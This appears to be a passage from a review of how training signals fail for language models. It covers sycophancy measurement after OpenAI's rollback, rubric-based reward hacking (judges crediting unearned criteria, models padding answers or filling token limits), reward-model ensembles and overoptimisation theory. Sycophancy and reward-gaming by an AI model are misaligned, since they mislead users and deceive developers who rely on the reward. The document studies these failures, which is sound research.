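After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers.

For GPT-5, released that August, it went further and used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports these scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better:

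| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early tests on real traffic, the main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. The GPT-4o in this comparison was a later version than the one OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI does not say whether the grader that supplied the training reward also measured these results. If it did, some of the measured drop may be sycophancy that the grader failed to detect.

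A sycophancy grader also has to distinguish flattery from justified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. The study's AI grader matched human judgements on about 92% of 398 examples. The researchers applied it to three public datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

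| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it is for agreeing with claims that deserve agreement. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So a developer could get opposite signals about the same fault, depending on whom they ask and how.

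Giving a model information about the user can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Most of the sycophancy was there before the models learned from preferences between answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These results are evidence against blaming human preferences for sycophancy in general. They provide little evidence about the April update, because none of the three models learned from thumbs-up and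 thumbs-down data from a live product in the way OpenAI describes.

### What users lose when a chatbot stops agreeing

Reducing sycophancy can lower the approval that developers also want. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and measured its accuracy while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The model was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

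They then had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written, assigning each person one of these versions or a mildly sycophantic one. People rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the strongly sycophantic version and the ordinary one did not differ significantly, although the two were 51 points apart in accuracy. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either, so the study does not show that flattery harmed the work. But a developer who chose a version by user satisfaction would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure.

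People value some of what a sycophancy score penalises. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), based on ratings by 877 people, divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People associated excitement with favourable qualities and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, and they tended to see sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. Penalising the total score could therefore remove warmth along with bad advice. According to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*, complaints about GPT-5's more muted tone led OpenAI to partly restore the previous model within 24 hours.

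### Long-term benefit as the objective

In its first post, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) described the aim as getting people to leave having done what they came for, rather than to stay longer. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness.

Return visits have the same weakness as the survey question Bakhshi and colleagues preferred, which asked about returning. Someone may come back because the chatbot solves problems or because it always takes their side. If the New York Times account is right, return visits helped the sycophantic version win its A/B test, so giving them more weight could have made the decision worse.

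A direct measure of well-being would be a better target, but well-being is slow to measure and hard to improve. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being. They also tested a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. The share of answers that encouraged such deference did not change substantially. This is better than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would suggest, but optimising harder against that model would not have corrected the problem. Sharma and colleagues therefore propose rewarding answers that support users' own judgement and using longer-term outcomes.

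## Rubrics: many written criteria in place of one score

A thumbs-up records approval of a whole answer but not the reason for it. Developers who want a more specific signal can use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for a single question. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. Developers use rubrics mainly where no program can check the answer, as in medical advice or open-ended science questions.

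### From marks to a reward

The usual combining rule is a weighted sum. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, criteria for things an answer should contain have positive weights and criteria for faults have negative ones. An answer earns the weight of each good criterion it meets and of each fault it avoids:

reward = [ Σ w × g (over positive weights) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |w|.

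Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 39 °C. A baby that young with a fever that high needs to see a doctor urgently.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care at once | 5 | Yes | No |
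| Explains how to take the temperature again | 2 | No | Yes |
| Lists three signs of dehydration | 2 | No | Yes |
| Advises frequent feeds | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a drug without asking the baby's weight | −3 | No | No |
| Reward | | 8/14 = 0.57 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

Answer B scores higher even though it omits the one piece of advice that matters, which has more than twice the weight of any other good criterion. Answer A would score higher only if that advice had a weight above 6, the total for the three easy criteria. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed have about 26 criteria per question, so a critical criterion may have to outweigh many more than three others combined.

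### What rubrics offer

The strongest argument for rubrics is that they extend reinforcement learning to questions without an answer key. A good medical answer has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and a rubric can cover each quality separately. Designers can read the criteria before training starts, and can delete a bad one or change a weight. Unlike a reward model that produces a single number, the judge can also explain every mark. In Mahmoud and colleagues' set-up, it writes an explanation with each verdict, so a person who doubts a mark can compare the explanation with the answer.

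Training on rubrics can also produce good results. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on rubrics for 12,519 medical questions. With a capable judge, its score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.316. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubrics for writing tasks. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one in at least 98% of the comparisons where they chose a winner.

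### Marks that the answer did not earn

A rubric reward can fail in two ways, and Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate them. In *verifier failure*, the judge marks a criterion as met when it is not. In *rubric-design failure*, the judge's marks are correct but the criteria leave out something important.

A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of which took part in training, first marked the same answers against the same criteria as the training judge. Any gap between the panel's reward and the training judge's therefore had to come from the judging. The panel later compared answers without a rubric, to look for faults in the rubrics themselves.

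In both medicine and science, the researchers trained one model with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three panel members rejected.

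With the cheap judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept climbing, but the panel's reward for medical answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the expensive judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the cheap judge in medicine, so the problem is not limited to very small models.

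This is another case of policy-induced shift. The 83% agreement on the untrained model's answers did little to predict that the panel would reject most of the new credits.

Inconsistent marking could account for part of the rise in the rejected share once real improvement slows, because a criterion that the judge credits, drops and credits again counts as new each time. The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, using a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the expensive training judge 80 and the cheap one between 74 and 77. The panel was therefore clearly better than the cheap judge but no better than the expensive one, so some of the expensive judge's apparent errors may be the panel's.

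The judge gave credit wrongly in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't the specific point. The cheap judge made about seven times as many errors as the expensive one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge leaves fewer loopholes, but all three types remain.

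Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as training succeeds. In all four runs, it tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was narrowest within 100 steps of when that reward peaked. But the gap measures only how far the model has learned to write what the rubric rewards, so it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric.

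### Correct marks for a worse answer

Such faults mattered even with the expensive judge. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they compared medical answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The study's detailed counts, which leave out ties, give 86% and 82%. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

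| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weights may explain this, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors and unwanted content held 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and a slightly smaller share of the second than before. Its answers became nearly three times as long. Answers that met more of the first kind also made more claims, including more false ones, though the share that were false hardly changed. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than the ways it might mislead, which nobody can list completely.

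The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions named the qualities in the table and stated that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and their evidence about the weights is a correlation.

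An experiment in the legal domain shows the extreme case of a composite objective that omits correctness. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) scored responses with a program rather than a rubric or judge. The program counted citations, legal jargon and words, and the reward added the three scores with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0%, the level of chance, to 7.2%. The main reason is that only 10.9% of its responses still gave an answer in the required form, down from 90.0%. The model had learned to fill the 256-token limit, which may have cut off the answer because it was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a correctness term would need a weight of more than about 2 before a bare correct answer could compete with the long responses, so adding the term with a small weight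 would not have been enough.

### Criteria that compensate for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. Its *coverage* score uses HealthBench's detailed criteria for each medical question, which resemble those used in training. Its *appropriateness* score uses a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

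The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase that kept the meaning could change it. Developers can run this inexpensive test on any rubric.

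The proposed fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the fever example, one group might contain the advice to get care and the drug fault, with a combined weight of 8, and the other might contain the three home-care criteria, with a combined weight of 6. Answer A still earns 0.57, but answer B falls to 6/14 = 0.43. Grouping also changes the reward for listing the signs of dehydration, from 2/14 in every case to 6/14 if the answer already meets the other two home-care criteria and nothing otherwise.

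ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, a condition that sets the group's score to zero, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares it with other changes to the reward.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
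| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups, with the criteria's original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One score from the judge for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Shorter answers and higher weights for critical criteria barely helped. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the combining rule matters. But most of the loss remained, and Mahmoud and colleagues may be right that the criteria miss important faults. The group scores are also still added together, so answer B would win again if the home-care group had a weight of 9.

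The last row weakens the case for giving separate marks. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did as well as ProRubric, without any grouping or rewriting.

Using rubrics to select training data worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned the model on published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and appropriateness rose to 66.3 with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. Choosing among six answers optimizes for the rubric score much less strongly than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. The quality of the answers may also be due to the model that wrote them. The same training lowered a larger model's score on a science benchmark by 12 points.

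### Essential criteria and checkable criteria

Some rubric criteria have a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock or the number of people in a picture. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check these wherever possible. A language model first extracts the value from the response, without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. A judge marks only the remaining criteria. It does not see the picture, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it.

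In a test of this marking system, removing the program hardly changed accuracy on ordinary responses (95.0% with it and 95.3% without it). But the share of marks that wrongly gave credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses without a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses designed to fool the judge. Optimisation favours responses that gain credit through such errors, but a team that tested only ordinary responses would have seen no reason to keep the program.

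Yu and colleagues separately label each criterion as essential or additional. The whole reward is zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This is a gate based on a criterion's importance rather than on whether a program can check it. Checkable criteria are not always the important ones. In the fever example, for instance, a program could easily confirm that an answer lists three signs of dehydration.

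They trained a model on three collections of picture questions and compared their method with a reward for the final answer alone. Average scores across 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the rubrics, and 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 without them. The gains are modest, and the comparison tests the whole method, so it does not isolate the effect of the gate. But most of these benchmarks grade the final answer, so the extra criteria improved the anchor metric. They probably helped because many of them reward steps towards the right answer, such as reading a picture correctly, whereas a reward for brevity can conflict with getting the answer right.

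### When the subject or the judge changes

The weighted sum does more damage in some subjects than in others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate model for each of four subjects and had two judges compare each one with the untrained model without using a rubric. The percentages in the table exclude ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
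|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The difference between medicine and science partly reflects how people write criteria. A model can meet many medical criteria by mentioning an item, but science criteria often require a derivation. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers. Grouping the science criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while rewriting them in ProRubric's way recovered 7.5. On a benchmark of research questions, where breadth is part of the aim, the plain sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1, so a rule that suits medical triage may be wrong for a literature review.

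In science, a team using only DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge would have reported a great success, while a team using only GPT-5.6-luna would have reported a clear failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's science answers even though it also scored them as less appropriate. In medicine, it agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65), but it did worse on questions about how complex a response should be (0.45 compared with 0.57), which matter most when training makes answers longer.

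### Is a rubric easier to interpret than one score?

For a single answer, a rubric is easier to interpret than one score. A doctor who sees that answer B failed the first criterion knows what is wrong with it, but couldn't tell that from a reward of 0.64. The separate marks also helped Mahmoud and colleagues find out what kinds of criteria the model had learned to satisfy.

A rubric score for a whole training run is harder to interpret than a single anchor metric. Every question has its own criteria, so an average of 0.43 has no fixed meaning. If the average rises, the answers may be better, the judge may be making more mistakes, or the model may be meeting more of the easy criteria. At 26 criteria per question, the medical training set would contain more than 300,000 criteria, too many for anyone to read. Mahmoud and colleagues needed an AI classifier to sort the criteria for just 500 questions.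 The judge's written explanations can also be wrong, since it gave one for each credit that the panel rejected.

Repairs to the rule for combining criteria make it harder to tell which ones an answer missed. A failing mark for a group of criteria does not identify those missed, and a single score for the whole checklist leaves no separate marks at all. In medicine, the rewards that best protected appropriateness therefore gave less information about individual answers.

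Designers can test a rubric's wording against known outcomes before relying on it. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) revised a judge's written criteria until its verdicts matched recorded successes and failures, then froze the text. On new customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, compared with 17.3% for a judge with a generic rubric. The difference is only three attempts, and the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant. The method also requires tasks with recorded outcomes, which few open-ended medical questions have.

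## Several reward models judging the same answer: do their errors cancel?

When one judge marks every criterion in a rubric, its mistakes can affect the whole score. Developers can instead use an *ensemble*, which combines several reward models' scores for the same answer. If one model overrates an answer and the others don't, the average should be closer to the truth than that model's score. The case for an ensemble therefore depends on its members making different mistakes.

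### What an average removes

Suppose that each of k proxies measures an answer's true value with an error that averages zero and has variance s², and that the errors of any two proxies have correlation c. The error variance of their average is

s² × (c + (1 − c)/k).

Adding proxies shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from errors that the proxies share.

When c = 0.1, the average of five proxies has an error variance of 0.28 s², so it is more accurate than an anchor metric with an error variance of 0.5 s². Now suppose a distribution shift raises c to 0.8 but leaves s² and the anchor's error unchanged. The average's error variance rises to 0.84 s², and the anchor is now more accurate. If c is 0.5 or more, the average is less accurate than this anchor no matter how many proxies it includes.

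The table shows how five proxies behave at four levels of correlation. Disagreement is the expected variance of the five scores around their own average, calculated with a formula from *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026).

| Correlation c | Error variance of the average | Number of independent proxies that would do as well | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 s² | 5.0 | 0.80 s² |
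| 0.1 | 0.28 s² | 3.6 | 0.72 s² |
| 0.375 | 0.50 s² | 2.0 | 0.50 s² |
| 0.8 | 0.84 s² | 1.2 | 0.16 s² |

The shift from 0.1 to 0.8 triples the error variance but cuts the disagreement by more than three quarters. An engineer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would think the ensemble had improved.

Afrin and Shihab prove that designers cannot detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If an answer were one point worse than assumed and every judge overrated it by one point more, the scores would not change. Designers therefore need an outside measurement. If that measurement is noisy, they cannot distinguish its noise from an error shared by all the judges, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measurements with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

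Recent studies of language models as judges have found that their errors are substantially correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. With that correlation, the average of five proxies would have an error variance of 0.51 s², about the same as the anchor in the example.

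Using models from different families makes errors less correlated, but not independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though together they did better than any single one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. All these figures come from fixed sets of items, so they don't show how the correlation changes when a policy learns to earn high scores.

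### Optimising against one reward model

The standard experiment on this kind of optimisation, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), tested one reward model at a time. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers in place of human judges. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

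They used both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the policy without any training, and its KL divergence from the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing from 4 answers gives a divergence of 0.64, choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.0.

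As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

Here α reflects the early gain and β the later decline. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not produce a better gold score at a given distance.

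Independent noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline in true value. If the score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true value, then on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in true value, so the true value keeps rising with the score. For the true value to fall, the error has to change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that keeps rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better.

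The pattern also appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. OpenAI reports that with GPT-3-generation models, reinforcement learning could usually reach a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall.

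A developer can't use these figures to predict where a new system will peak, because fitting the curve requires the gold score. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The gold score also came from a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be too correlated with each other for the results to carry over to human judgements.

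### Three ways to combine five reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with ensembles and compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum and a *variance-penalised* rule. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean, which lowers the result when the models disagree about an answer. The table applies all three rules to invented scores, using a multiple of 0.5 for the variance penalty.

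| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Poor, but one model overrates it | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor, but all five overrate it | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The minimum and the variance-penalised rule both rank the sound answer above the one that a single model overrates, but no rule rejects the answer that all five models overrate.

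Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In one condition they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, again using a larger reward model as the gold standard.

Without label noise, all three rules avoided overoptimisation and improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average for single reward models. With noise, the improvement was about 75%, and only the mean overoptimised. In reinforcement learning, the other two rules also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles of four and five reward models did about equally well.

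The researchers also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had apparently found answers that some models overrated and others did not, which are the errors an ensemble can detect.

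### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They studied three tasks. Two of them, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference data, and the third rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with their source. To vary how much the reward models had in common, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Pretraining is the general training on text that comes before any training on preferences. For each task, they then turned each language model into five reward models with different random seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

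On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on both preference tasks. It was therefore impossible to tell from test accuracy which model would be a safer target for optimisation.

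The researchers compared ensembles of five whose members had separate pretraining with ensembles of five that shared it. They measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy. In best-of-n sampling with the largest models and the mean rule, the results were:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Preferred to the original policy's summary |
|---|---|
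| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining thus more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble, but pretraining five models takes a lot of compute. The models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared pretraining, which takes less compute but makes the models less diverse.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did, and it produced failures that ensembles did not prevent because every member rewarded them. The share of assistant answers in list form rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries rewarded for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. Eisenstein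 and colleagues found these changes by looking for traits in the outputs that differed sharply from the training data.

Reinforcement learning also made the reward models agree less on average about how to rank summaries. A shift can still raise the correlation between errors, because the researchers measured the correlation of scores within sets of five outputs, not of errors. If all five summaries are too long and every model overrates long summaries, the shared error barely affects the ranking. The models can disagree more about which summary is best and still all reward the policy for writing longer ones. The example in which c rises to 0.8 is a simplification, since optimisation can increase both individual and shared errors.

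Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for outputs far from their training data. On those outputs, all the models in an ensemble can overgeneralize the same learned pattern, such as scoring longer answers higher.

The larger reward model used as an evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen this data, detected more cases in which further optimisation made the outputs worse.

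The two studies disagree about how best to combine the reward models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, though the cautious rules had a slight advantage on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that the minimum worked better. Label noise and small models probably explain part of the disagreement, because they lead each reward model to make more errors that the others don't share, and cautious rules can catch those errors.

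Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so one model may score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the other models do. This offset doesn't change which answer has the highest mean score, but it could make the minimum depend on that model alone, which would defeat the purpose of an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model to keep its scores centred near zero.

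### Newer ensembles and unfamiliar inputs

More varied ensembles have not removed the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". It rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but later in training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers could see this because the problems had known answers, which provided a check independent of the reward.

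Running several reward models also takes more computation. *Weight averaging* reduces this by averaging the parameters of several trained reward models into one, so each answer is scored only once. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a merged reward model, reports that earlier work used weight averaging to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar data. But a single score doesn't show where the original models disagree, so designers cannot apply the minimum or the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging has used only models with shared pretraining.

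Reward models tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs even before anyone optimises against them. They score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which uses new human-written prompts, than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark was also designed to be harder, so unfamiliarity accounts for only part of the drop. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models adapt when prompts call for different styles, such as a formal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. One of the stronger models chose the right answer in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

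Unfamiliar answers may reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts, but to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Optimising a policy also changes its answers, though rarely at random.

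*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit the reward. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Their weaknesses varied by type of alteration, and an ensemble needs such variety for its members' errors to cancel. But two models from different families both did worse than chance on one type, "hedge stripping", preferring the good answer in only 21% and 40% of pairs. An ensemble of those two would probably have the same weakness. Larger models were not reliably better either, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most types.

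### When the highest scores are mostly error

An average can also fail because of a few enormous errors. Afrin and Shihab show how much a search for high scores can magnify errors that have no such extremes. If v is the error variance of the average and a developer picks the best of K answers, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by at most

√(2 × v × log K),

ignoring errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally. With s = 1 and K = 64, this limit is 1.53 for five proxies with c = 0.1, 2.04 for the anchor and 2.64 for five proxies with c = 0.8. Searching through 4,096 answers instead of 64 raises each limit by only 41%.

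The limit does not apply to *heavy-tailed* errors, whose chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose an answer's true value exceeds t with probability e^−t, and its error, which is independent of its value, exceeds t with probability 1/t² (for t above 1). An error above 3 is about twice as likely as a true value above 3, and an error above 20 is about 1.2 million times as likely as a true value above 20. Very high scores are therefore almost always the result of error, and selecting answers with such scores adds almost nothing to the true value.

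*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping the KL divergence small does not prevent this. The proof uses a policy that behaves like the reference policy except that it produces answers with extreme rewards slightly more often. In the table, the new policy gives answers with errors above t just often enough to raise the average reward by at least 10. The heavy tail is 1/t² and the light tail is e^−t.

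| Error above t | Share of such answers under the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same increase in reward with ever smaller divergence from the reference policy. At least 99% of its answers are unchanged, and the rest get their scores from error, so the average true value barely changes. With the light tail, extreme answers are so rare under the reference policy that making them more common requires a divergence of about 10.

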